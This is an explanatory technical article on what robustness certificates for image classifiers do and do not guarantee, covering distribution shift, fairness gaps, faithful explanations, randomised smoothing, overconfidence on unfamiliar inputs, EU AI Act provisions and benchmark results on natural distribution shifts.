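# Out-of-distribution failure, unfairness and weak explanations as limits of robustness in machine learning

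## What a robustness guarantee covers and the three things it leaves open

Robustness, in machine learning, is the ability of a model to keep giving the same answer when its input changes a little. Interest in it began with a weakness of deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition. An attacker can make a network misclassify a photograph by altering it so slightly that no person would notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and a model that resists such inputs adversarially robust. Many defences stopped existing attacks but failed against newer ones, which led researchers to develop certificates. A certificate is a mathematical proof, for one input, that no change within a stated size can alter the model's answer.

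It is easy to mistake a robustness certificate for a broader guarantee than it is. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) warn about this in the Broader Impact statement of *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, a paper that enlarged the range of changes a common kind of certificate can cover. They write that a prediction can be "highly robust" and "consistently incorrect". In their example, an air traffic control model might behave extremely badly in a situation that its training never included, while an inexperienced user takes the guarantee to mean that the system tolerates every fault. Fear of adversarial inputs had been one of the main things keeping such models out of aircraft and cars, so a partial guarantee could lead to their being used there too early. The authors name three problems that robustness does not solve, "and many others": models carry no guarantee of accuracy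 on out-of-distribution data (data from a different process than the one that produced the training data), they can be unfair, and nobody can readily explain their answers.

The paper does not test this warning. Its experiments use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, and none involves unfamiliar data, groups of people or explanations. But part of the warning follows from the definition of robustness, so it needs no experiment.

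### What the guarantee states

Write f for the model, x for an input (an image, say, as a list of pixel values) and d for a change to that input. The model is robust at x up to size r if

f(x + d) = f(x) for every change d with ‖d‖ ≤ r.

The certified radius at x is the largest r that a certificate covers. The double bars stand for a chosen measure of size. Suppose a change adds 0.3 to one pixel value and 0.4 to another. Its size is 2 if one counts the altered values (the L0 measure), 0.7 if one adds up the alterations (L1), 0.5 by ordinary straight-line distance (L2), and 0.4 if only the largest alteration counts (L∞). The strength of a method's guarantees can depend on which measure is chosen. Mohapatra and colleagues work with randomised smoothing, a method that gives the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input. Gaussian (bell-curve) noise yields near-optimal guarantees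 in L2 but poor ones in L1, while uniform noise yields near-optimal guarantees in L1 but poor ones in L2.

The formula compares the model's answers only with each other, not with the correct answer. A classifier that answers "ship" to every picture therefore has an infinite certified radius at every input, under any measure of size, but it is wrong nine times in ten if the pictures come from ten equally common classes. Ordinary classifiers have a milder form of this problem, since a certificate at an input x where the model is wrong proves that it gives the same wrong answer everywhere within the radius.

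Accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y when the pair (x, y) is drawn at random from a distribution P. It averages over many inputs, requires the correct answers, and depends on P as well as on the model. Unlike robustness, which covers every change near one input, accuracy on typical inputs doesn't show how the model behaves on their neighbours.

Researchers do measure robustness and correctness together. Mohapatra and colleagues report "certified accuracy" at radius R, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least R. A model that always answers "ship" would score badly on this measure because it would mislabel most images. But certified accuracy is an average over one test set. For a new image in use, the user gets a certified radius but no true label to check the model's answer against.

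Some researchers define robustness more broadly. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, surveyed 380 papers and concluded that the concept was ill-defined. They distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which is a model's ability to keep its performance under ordinary disturbances such as image noise from poor light. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes further and counts a system as robust if it stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Robustness in this sense would include accuracy on unfamiliar data. The certificates described above do not establish it, and CSET notes that modern machine learning has no safety guarantees, unlike the control theory used for aircraft.

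### Accuracy when the data change

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same process that produced the training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and answers has changed.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a classifier might be right on 98% of daytime photographs and 70% of night-time ones. If 95% of the test photographs are from daytime, its accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%. If it is then used where 60% of the photographs are from night-time, its accuracy falls to 81.2%, even though the model and the certified radius at each photograph have not changed.

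Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Suppose a diagnostic model catches 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half of 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. In a screening programme where 20 of 1,000 people are ill, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Overall accuracy is 90% in both places, but nine in ten alarms are correct at the clinic and fewer than one in six are correct in the screening programme.

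Under concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a university textbook (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), gives a fitting example, a model that predicts loungewear sales from the date. The model might have worked well until governments announced the Covid lockdowns, after which the old relation between date and sales no longer held. Stability does not help here, because a model that keeps giving its old answer is now wrong.

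Real distribution shifts usually combine several kinds of change. Nobody can bound a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data without some assumption about how the two distributions differ.

### Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

An average can also hide who bears the errors. For a diagnostic model, the false-negative rate of a group g is the share of its ill members whom the model declares healthy:

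FNR(g) = Pr[ f(x) = healthy | y = ill, group = g ].

A group's false-negative rate is the share of its ill members whom the model declares healthy, and its false-positive rate is the share of its healthy members whom the model declares ill. On one common definition, a model is fair if these rates are equal between groups, and the fairness gap is the difference between them. For example, among 1,000 ill patients, a model might miss 90 of the 900 in a larger group and 30 of the 100 in a smaller one. Its overall false-negative rate is 12%, close to the larger group's 10%, but the smaller group's rate is 30%, which makes the gap 20 percentage points. All 120 missed diagnoses could still carry a robustness certificate, because a certificate applies to a single input and doesn't take group membership into account.

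A claim about fairness means little unless we know which error or rate it concerns. Mucsányi and colleagues point to another definition, demographic disparity, which compares how often each group is accepted or rejected, regardless of whether the decisions were correct. Equal error rates are also an incomplete measure. If the clinic and the screening programme above were two groups of people, both would have false-negative and false-positive rates of 10%, so the fairness gap would be zero on both counts. The probability that an alarm is correct would still differ considerably between the groups.

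### Explanations, plausible and faithful

An explanation is an account of why a model gave its answer, and it may come from a separate method or from the model itself. It is plausible if a knowledgeable person finds it convincing, and faithful if it reports what determined the answer. An explanation can have one of these properties and entirely lack the other, as a toy model small enough to check by hand can demonstrate.

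Suppose a model takes two features of a chest X-ray as input, each present (1) or absent (0): a shadow on the lung, L, and a marker that the hospital printed in the corner, M. It computes the score 0.1 × L + 0.9 × M and outputs "ill" if the score exceeds 0.5. In the training data, every ill patient happens to have both features and every healthy patient has neither, so the model classifies all of them correctly. But the shadow is nearly irrelevant to the output. Removing it from an ill patient's image lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.9, which still gives "ill", while removing only the marker lowers the score to 0.1, which gives "healthy". An explanation that cites the shadow will seem sensible to a radiologist, but a faithful explanation would cite the marker.

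The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. The toy model's certified radii are exact because, for a model this simple, the radius is the L2 distance from the input to the line where the score equals 0.5.

| Shadow L | Marker M | Score | Model's answer | Truth | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | ill | ill | 0.55 |
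| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | healthy | healthy | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | healthy | ill | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | ill | healthy | 0.44 |

The training data contain only the cases in the upper two rows. The cases in the third row would come from a hospital that prints no markers. The model misses every ill patient there, yet its radius is still four-fifths as large as when it is correct. The size of the radius is therefore a poor indicator of whether a prediction is correct, at least for this model.

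### One problem or several

The toy model fails on new data and bases its answers on a bad reason. It also becomes unfair if one group of patients attends the hospital that prints markers and another attends the hospital that does not, because the false-negative rate is then 0% in one group and 100% in the other. All three problems come from the model's reliance on M, so the example supports the view that the three open matters have one cause.

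Mucsányi and colleagues explain that training rewards a model for predicting the label, and nothing in ordinary training stops it from using a spurious cue, such as the highway behind a car instead of the car's body. They call a dataset "diagonal" when several cues vary together perfectly, as L and M do above. A model can then predict every training label from any one of the cues, and no one can tell from the data alone which cue the designer intended. If this is the underlying cause, a model that learned the right features should handle unfamiliar data better, treat groups more fairly and give better explanations at the same time.

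Relying on the right features does not prevent every failure. The diagnostic model in the screening programme used no shortcut, but its alarms still became unreliable because the disease was rarer. A disease may also produce fainter signs in one group than in another, so that a model using the right features still misses more of that group's cases. And a network with millions of parameters can rely on the right features and still be hard to understand. For reasons like these, many researchers treat robustness, fairness and explainability as separate subjects. Tocchetti and colleagues class explainability and fairness as fields adjacent to robustness, each with its own measures, and part of their survey covers the trade-offs that arise when a method for improving robustness affects either of them.

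Another position is that the problems are partly one problem under different measures of "small change". Replace the condition ‖d‖ ≤ r by a set S(x) of inputs that ought to receive the same answer as x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

If S(x) is a ball of tiny pixel changes, this is adversarial robustness. If it contains the same scene under another camera or in worse weather, it is robustness to a type of distribution shift. If it contains the same case with only the person's sex or skin colour altered, it is a kind of fairness. Mucsányi and colleagues connect the first two by classifying adversarial inputs as one type of out-of-distribution test. In their example, a system that recognises people in an office may have to recognise a colleague in a party costume, in the jacket that another colleague always wears, or behind a mask meant to defeat the system. Only the test with the mask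 is adversarial.

Whether a change counts as small depends heavily on the measure. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If every value rose by a tenth of the full scale, a person would see the same picture, slightly brighter, but the L2 size of the change would be 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is eleven times a certified radius of 0.5. Similarly, removing the marker in the toy model is a change of size 1, well beyond either radius, though a radiologist would say that nothing had changed.

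The proposal also has limits. The generalised formula still doesn't include the true label y, so a classifier that always answers "ship" passes for every choice of S. Nobody can list in advance all the ways another hospital's images will differ. Checking that the answer stays the same when one person's record is changed cannot establish equal false-negative rates, because that requires comparing different people in two groups.

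These positions lead to different expectations, which experiments can help test. If the problems are separate, the same model should often do well on some measures of robustness, accuracy under shift, fairness and faithfulness and badly on others. If they share a cause, removing shortcuts should help with several at once. If they differ mainly in how change is measured, training a model to resist one set of changes should also help it resist similar changes, but help less as the changes become less similar.

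### How the EU's AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers these matters in several articles as part of its requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fourth paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Its fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples and data poisoning (the manipulation of training data). Under the Act, a certificate against adversarial changes would therefore be evidence about cybersecurity, while "robustness" is closer to reliability when ordinary problems occur.

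Article 10 covers data, including providers' duty to detect, prevent and correct bias. Article 13 covers transparency, so that organisations using a system can interpret its output. Article 15 overlaps with Article 10, because its fourth paragraph also covers bias in systems that keep learning and receive their own outputs as inputs. But the separation is deliberate enough that, when it amended the Act in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, listed bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency as distinct risks.

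The amendment left the wording of Articles 13 and 15 unchanged, as the enacted text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under the amendment, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but not those on accuracy or resilience against faults. A new Article 4a replaces the fifth paragraph of Article 10 and lets providers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, where they need it to detect and correct bias. This matters for the error rates above because a provider cannot compute a group's false-negative rate without knowing who belongs to the group.

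None of these duties applies yet. The amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the reason was delays in technical standards and in the appointment of national authorities. In civil aviation, the field of Mohapatra and colleagues' example, the requirements take effect indirectly, because the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts detailed rules under the EU's existing aviation law.

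## A certified image classifier that is stable and wrong

The toy X-ray model has two inputs and a straight boundary between its answers, so anyone can work out its certified radius by hand. A network that recognises photographs may take in more than a hundred thousand values, and its boundary is too complicated to trace. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported that no exact certification method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. They analysed randomised smoothing, which avoids the problem by building a second classifier from the network and certifying that instead.

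### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Randomised smoothing turns a trained network f into a new, "smoothed" classifier. To classify an image x, it adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the class that f returns most often. The standard deviation of the noise, s, sets its strength. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so noise with s = 0.5 makes a picture very grainy. Ordinary training doesn't include such pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy images.

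Let p be the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change smaller, in straight-line (L2) distance, than

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With s = 0.5, the certified radius is about 1.16 when p = 0.99 and about 0.34 when p = 0.75.

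Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to count how often the network picks that class. From the count they calculate a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is above one half, they put it into the formula, and the resulting certificate also has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Otherwise, the procedure abstains.

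The sampling also limits the size of the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9 at s = 0.5. The classifier that always outputs "ship" would therefore get a radius of 1.9, although its true radius is infinite.

The formula treats all the losing classes as a single class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a fuller version, R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the runner-up. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 5%, the short formula gives no certificate, while the fuller one gives a radius of 0.38 at s = 0.5. The fuller version poses a harder statistical problem because both probabilities need bounds that hold at the same time.

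### Why the bound holds

Suppose we know only that f returns "dog" on 99% of the noisy copies of x. If an attacker changes x by d, every noisy copy also shifts by d. How many votes could "dog" lose?

It loses most if f gives other answers where the ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original's is highest. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of d, and rises with that distance. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to d, with "dog" on the near side and another class on the far side. The argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics about how best to tell two distributions apart.

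Since 1% of the original cloud lies beyond this boundary, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from x, or 1.16 when s = 0.5. In general, after a change d, "dog" keeps at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/s) of the votes. This lower bound is 88% for a change of size 0.58 and falls to 50% at 1.16, where a majority is no longer guaranteed.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot certify a radius larger than R, because for any change bigger than R, some network with the same vote shares would give a different smoothed answer. Real networks are seldom this fragile, and Delattre and colleagues describe a persistent gap between the robustness that smoothed classifiers show under attack and the robustness that certificates establish. They narrow it by also using a limit on how fast the network's scores can change.

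### How much a radius of 1.16 covers

An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. No one would notice if every value rose by one grey level out of 255, but the size of that change is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52, which is outside the certificate. A change spread evenly over the picture stays inside only if it is smaller than about three-quarters of a grey level per value.

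The same radius allows larger changes to individual pixels when fewer pixels change. As Cohen and colleagues measure it, a change of size 1 could alter ten pixels by 80 levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8. The smoothed classifier may well give the same answer for the brighter photograph, but the certificate does not establish that.

### The same certificate for an unfamiliar image

This derivation uses neither the correct label nor the training data. Cohen and colleagues point out that their theorem "assumes nothing about f", so it works for networks of any design. For the same reason, the calculation does not change when the input is one the network was not trained to handle.

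CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including dogs, cats and horses, but no apes. Suppose someone gives a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier a photograph of a chimpanzee, and f returns "dog" on 99% of the noisy copies. At s = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.16, the same as for a photograph of a dog classified at that rate. The certificate is valid because the smoothed classifier returns "dog" for every picture within that distance. But all ten classes are wrong for a chimpanzee, even though no attacker has altered the photograph.

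The procedure might abstain on the chimpanzee if the votes were split between several classes. But the method doesn't make votes split on unfamiliar images, and they also split on familiar ones. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ordinary ImageNet photographs, their faster prediction routine, which gives no certificate, abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000. Abstention depends on how close the vote is and how many copies are counted, so it is a poor test of whether an image is unfamiliar.

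### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy measures correctness as well as stability, but only on test images that people have labelled. In the usual experiments, those images also come from the same collection as the training data.

Many certified answers can be wrong even without distribution shift. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran randomised smoothing on ImageNet and certified 70.1% of the images at a radius of 0.14, but certified accuracy was 56.1%. On the usual definition of certified accuracy, the difference of 14 percentage points is images that were certified but misclassified, about one in five of those certified.

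The main alternative to smoothing limits how fast a network's scores can change. If the winning class's lead over any rival can shrink by at most K for each unit of change in the input, and its smallest lead is m, then no change smaller than the radius m/K can overturn the result. The simplest way to find K is to multiply the limits of all the layers, but for ordinary networks the product is usually so large that the radius is tiny. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks largely from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations, so each such layer has a limit of 1 and does not increase the product. They trained models of up to two billion parameters this way. The certificates hold with certainty and need no sampling, but as with smoothing, their calculation does not use the image's label.

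The table gives their best ImageNet result at each radius and the CIFAR-10 results of their largest model, which they trained on additional computer-generated images. Ordinary accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Test set | Radius (L2) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
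| ImageNet | 1.00 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These are large improvements for certificates of this type. The previous comparable model had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at radius 1 on ImageNet. Smoothing still does better on this dataset. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% at radius 1 in 2019, on a sample of 500 images, although their guarantee has a small chance of error and required 100,000 runs of the network per image. With either method, greater stability lowers accuracy. When Cohen and colleagues raised s from 0.25 to 1, which allows larger radii, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% to 44%.

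Sampling on this scale is too slow for many uses. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet images with Cohen and colleagues' settings would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. They train a second network to predict the vote shares in a single run, then subtract a safety margin calibrated on separate images. Zargarbashi and colleagues also replace the full certificate with a faster check, and they calibrate how often it wrongly approves an answer that an attacker has changed. In their ImageNet test, the faster check approved 56.1% of images and needed one run of the network, compared with 1,950 for the full certificate.

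Reducing the computation in these ways makes the guarantee depend on the data. Park and colleagues need calibration images from the distribution on which the model will be used. Zargarbashi and colleagues make a similar assumption about the images before any attack, and note that their guarantee is an average that may not hold for a particular input, class or subpopulation. A full smoothing certificate remains valid for the chimpanzee, but it isn't evidence that the answer is right. With the certificates that need less computation, even the claim of stability may fail on a new kind of image.

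### Whether certified robustness provides security

The same gap matters to anyone defending a system against deliberate attack. In "Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object to the common description of a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The radius is the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, and the two distances are the same only if the model's current classification is correct.

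An image that an attacker has already altered can therefore receive its own certificate. In the earlier example of a flat boundary, suppose a photograph of a dog lies 1.16 from the boundary. If an attacker moves the image by 2 straight towards the boundary, it ends up 0.84 past it and receives a certified radius of 0.84 for the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with an image.

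That is correct, but the certificate is still useful to a defender who assumes a limit on the attacker. If attackers can change an image by at most 1, and the system accepts only answers with a certified radius above 1, the original image must lie inside the certified region around the received one, so both get the same answer. In the example, a wrong answer would pass this check only if the attacker had moved the photograph by more than 2.16. An attack may still have taken place, but no attack within the limit can have changed the result. Cullen and colleagues grant that the answer stays constant against an attacker with a known limit.

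Cullen and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that a certificate is limited by the distance measure it uses. Attackers can rotate or shift a picture, which may be a huge change in L2 distance but hardly matters to a person. They can also change every value slightly. Cullen and colleagues derive how far a certificate in one measure protects against changes in another. For an ImageNet photograph, an L2 radius of 1.16 covers arbitrary changes to all the values only up to about three-quarters of a grey level each, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who may alter every value by a full level. Cullen and colleagues add that certified radii can help attackers by showing how far away the nearest successful change must be, so they recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access to the model.

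The paper also argues more broadly that certificates may become "security theater", because people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protection. This is plausible, but the paper gives little support for it. Cullen and colleagues rely partly on an analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals, where companies might use a formal guarantee as advertising. They cite no study of how people who run certified models behave, and they describe certification research as still far from practical use. They also accept, with reservations, the reply that partial protection is better than none. Whether the benefit outweighs the false confidence depends on how users behave, which the mathematics of certificates can't determine.

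### High confidence far from the training data

A user who cannot rely on the radius for a warning might look at the network's confidence instead. This is a different number from p. A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k the probability

e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes).

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It would be a useful warning if it fell whenever the input was unlike the training data.

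Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the opposite happens in ReLU networks, a very common type. These networks are built from units that pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes its scores in each region with a linear formula. If all the values of almost any input are multiplied by an ever larger number, the input eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. Within that region, every score follows a straight line as the multiplier grows. Unless two classes have formulas that differ only by a constant, one line almost always has a greater slope than the rest, so its lead grows without limit.

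Suppose a classifier has two classes and, far from the training data, their scores are 2t and t, where t is the factor multiplying the input. Confidence in the first class rises from 73% at t = 1 to 99.995% at t = 10, although the input is ten times further from the origin and nothing in the training data supports the answer.

The same growing lead also makes the answer more stable. A ReLU network's scores can change only at a limited rate, so the distance to the nearest input with a different answer grows with the lead. Nearly all noisy copies then receive the same class, and the certified radius rises until it reaches the limit set by sampling. In these directions, confidence and certified robustness both increase as the input becomes less like the training data.

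As Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore cannot be scaled up without limit. Experiments are needed to show how networks behave at the distances real images can reach. Researchers have found networks to be highly confident on real images from outside their classes, but not on every one.

Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from its data. They also found that rescaling a ReLU network's outputs after training cannot solve the problem, and suggested changing the training. They filled half of each training batch with noise images. For each one, they searched nearby for the version on which the network was most confident,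 then trained the network to be less confident there. This lowered confidence considerably, including on unrelated datasets, but the search can miss the worst case, so the method gives no guarantee.

### Certified low confidence on outliers

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses a proof instead of a search. Its training method, GOOD, puts an upper limit on the network's confidence for every image within a given distance of an outlier, an image that belongs to none of the classes. Distance here is the largest change to any single pixel value (L∞).

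The proof follows ranges of values through the network. If one input to a unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the unit computes twice the first minus the second, then its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on how much any class's score can exceed another's. Suppose this limit is 0.97 for every pair of classes in a ten-class network. The winning class then has a probability of at most 1 / (1 + 9 × e^(−0.97)), which is just under 23%. During training, GOOD lowers these limits for a large collection of outliers while the network learns its normal task.

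Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the result with a photograph of a chimpanzee and networks trained on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network was overconfident on the photograph. A network trained to give low confidence on outliers did so for the original photograph, but became overconfident after barely visible changes of at most 0.01 to each pixel value. For one of the GOOD networks, they proved that confidence stays below 22.7% under every such change. Equal confidence in all ten classes would be 10%. If a system used this network and sent every image with confidence below 50% to a person, it would still send this photograph after any change of that size.

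The guarantees held at distances of 0.3 for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, 0.03 for one that recognizes house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The outliers used in training came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures, with the images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 removed. The guarantees also held for other kinds of outlier. For example, the digit network could tell letters from digits, though its training included no letters. Accuracy on the normal task hardly fell, whereas certified robustness on familiar images usually reduces accuracy considerably.

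The method was difficult to apply to CIFAR-10 because the collection of outliers still contained some pictures of dogs, ships and other CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing the network to be unsure about every outlier also made it unsure about many images it was supposed to recognise. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the strict requirement only to a chosen share of the outliers, the ones for which it was easiest to meet. A guarantee is thus hardest to get for outliers that resemble the familiar classes, which are also the most likely to cause mistakes.

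Researchers summarise such results with a detection score, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen outlier. A guaranteed score assumes the worst permitted change to every outlier. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) gives guaranteed scores for CIFAR-10 networks against the objects and animals of CIFAR-100, house numbers, scenes from the LSUN dataset, and smooth random noise. Each score applies only to the collection tested.

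For a particular outlier, the calculation can show that low confidence is stable, meaning that small changes to the image will not make the network confident about it. This does not prove that the network can recognize unfamiliar images in general. For a new outlier, the same calculation may give an upper limit on confidence of 20% or 95%, and no theorem determines in advance which. An earlier method by Meinke and Hein guarantees that confidence decreases far from the training data, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it gives no meaningful guarantee for images close to the familiar ones.

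These methods also define an outlier as something that belongs to none of the classes. A dog photographed by someone else, in another place and with another camera, still belongs to the class "dog", so the network should recognise it, not be certified to have low confidence in it. Only tests on new, labelled photographs can show how often it recognises such images.

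## Robust image classifiers tested on newly collected photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran such tests on a large scale, measuring the accuracy of 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, with about a billion predictions in all. Of these classifiers, 86 used some method meant to make them robust. Some had undergone adversarial training, on inputs altered to cause errors. Others were the networks Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images for randomised smoothing.

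The conditions included synthetic shifts, in which researchers modify existing test images, and natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs collected in a different way. For the synthetic shifts, Taori and colleagues used 38 corruptions, such as blur, artificial fog and JPEG compression, as well as changes of artistic style and adversarial attacks. The natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a second test set made by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows household and similar objects in a variety of scenes. Four more tests use video frames, and ImageNet-A consists of web pictures that ResNet-50, a standard network, had misclassified.

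People had checked the labels in the natural test sets, and a separate experiment found that humans do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. So if a network does worse on ImageNetV2, the cause is unlikely to be wrong labels or photographs that are harder for everyone.

### Accuracy beyond what the old test predicts

Networks that do better on the original ImageNet test usually do better on new photographs too. Among 78 standard networks, which had no robustness method and no extra training data, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. All of them did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original. A new method may therefore raise accuracy on new photographs only because it makes the network better in general. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

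ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of network f on the original and shifted tests. The function β gives the accuracy on the shifted test expected of a standard network with the same original accuracy as f. To find β, Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fit a straight line to the converted accuracies of the standard networks.

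Suppose standard networks that score 60% on the original test score 47% on the new photographs, and those that score 76% score 64%. Improving a standard network from 60% to 76% adds 17 points on the new photographs but leaves its effective robustness at zero. Now suppose adversarial training lowers the better network's accuracy to 60% on the original test and 52% on the new photographs. Its effective robustness rises to 52 − 47 = 5 points, but its accuracy on the new photographs changes by 52 − 64 = −12 points. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, and they argue that a useful method should make both effective and relative robustness positive.

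### What adversarial training and smoothing gained

The table compares six versions of ResNet-50 from their results. Accuracy under attack is the average over four attacks, which changed each pixel value by at most two grey levels or the whole image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
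|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, widely used version | 76.1% | 21% | −0.77 |
| Ordinary, Cohen and colleagues' version | 75.7% | 21% | 0.31 |
| Noisy images, s = 0.25 | 70.3% | 64% | 0.28 |
| Noisy images, s = 1 | 53.1% | 52% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial, low-cost method | 60.5% | 57% | −0.03 |
| Adversarial, large L∞ changes | 47.9% | 47% | 1.35 |

Training on noisy images tripled accuracy under attack but did not raise effective robustness above that of Cohen and colleagues' ordinary network. The two ordinary networks differ by about a point, so most of the other differences in the last column are too small to mean much. The network with the highest value, 1.35, misclassifies more than half of the original photographs.

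Across all the non-standard networks, resistance to attack had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while resistance to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24. Robustness often failed to transfer even between synthetic shifts. Networks trained on one corruption were mostly robust only to that one, and adversarially trained networks did worse than expected on images with reduced contrast.

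Adversarial training improved effective robustness more on the video tests. In two of them, a frame counts as correct only if the network also classifies up to 20 neighbouring frames correctly, all of which look almost the same to a person. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of these tests and 4.9 on the other. This fits the view that robustness to one set of changes helps with similar changes, since consecutive frames differ slightly, somewhat as an image and its adversarial version do. However, relative robustness was negative on average, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for the ResNet-50 versions. Adversarial training had reduced accuracy so much that the ordinary network still did better on the shifted frames.

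The results on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, are more favourable. One adversarially trained network, which also had layers designed to remove noise, achieved an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Another network, trained with adversarial images as additional data, classified 57.8% of the renditions correctly, the highest accuracy of any network trained on ImageNet alone. Similarity is unlikely to explain these results, because a painting of a dog differs from a photograph of one far more than two frames of a video differ from each other. Taori and colleagues do not identify the reason, but they show that adversarial training can help considerably with some natural shifts, even though it does almost nothing on ImageNetV2.

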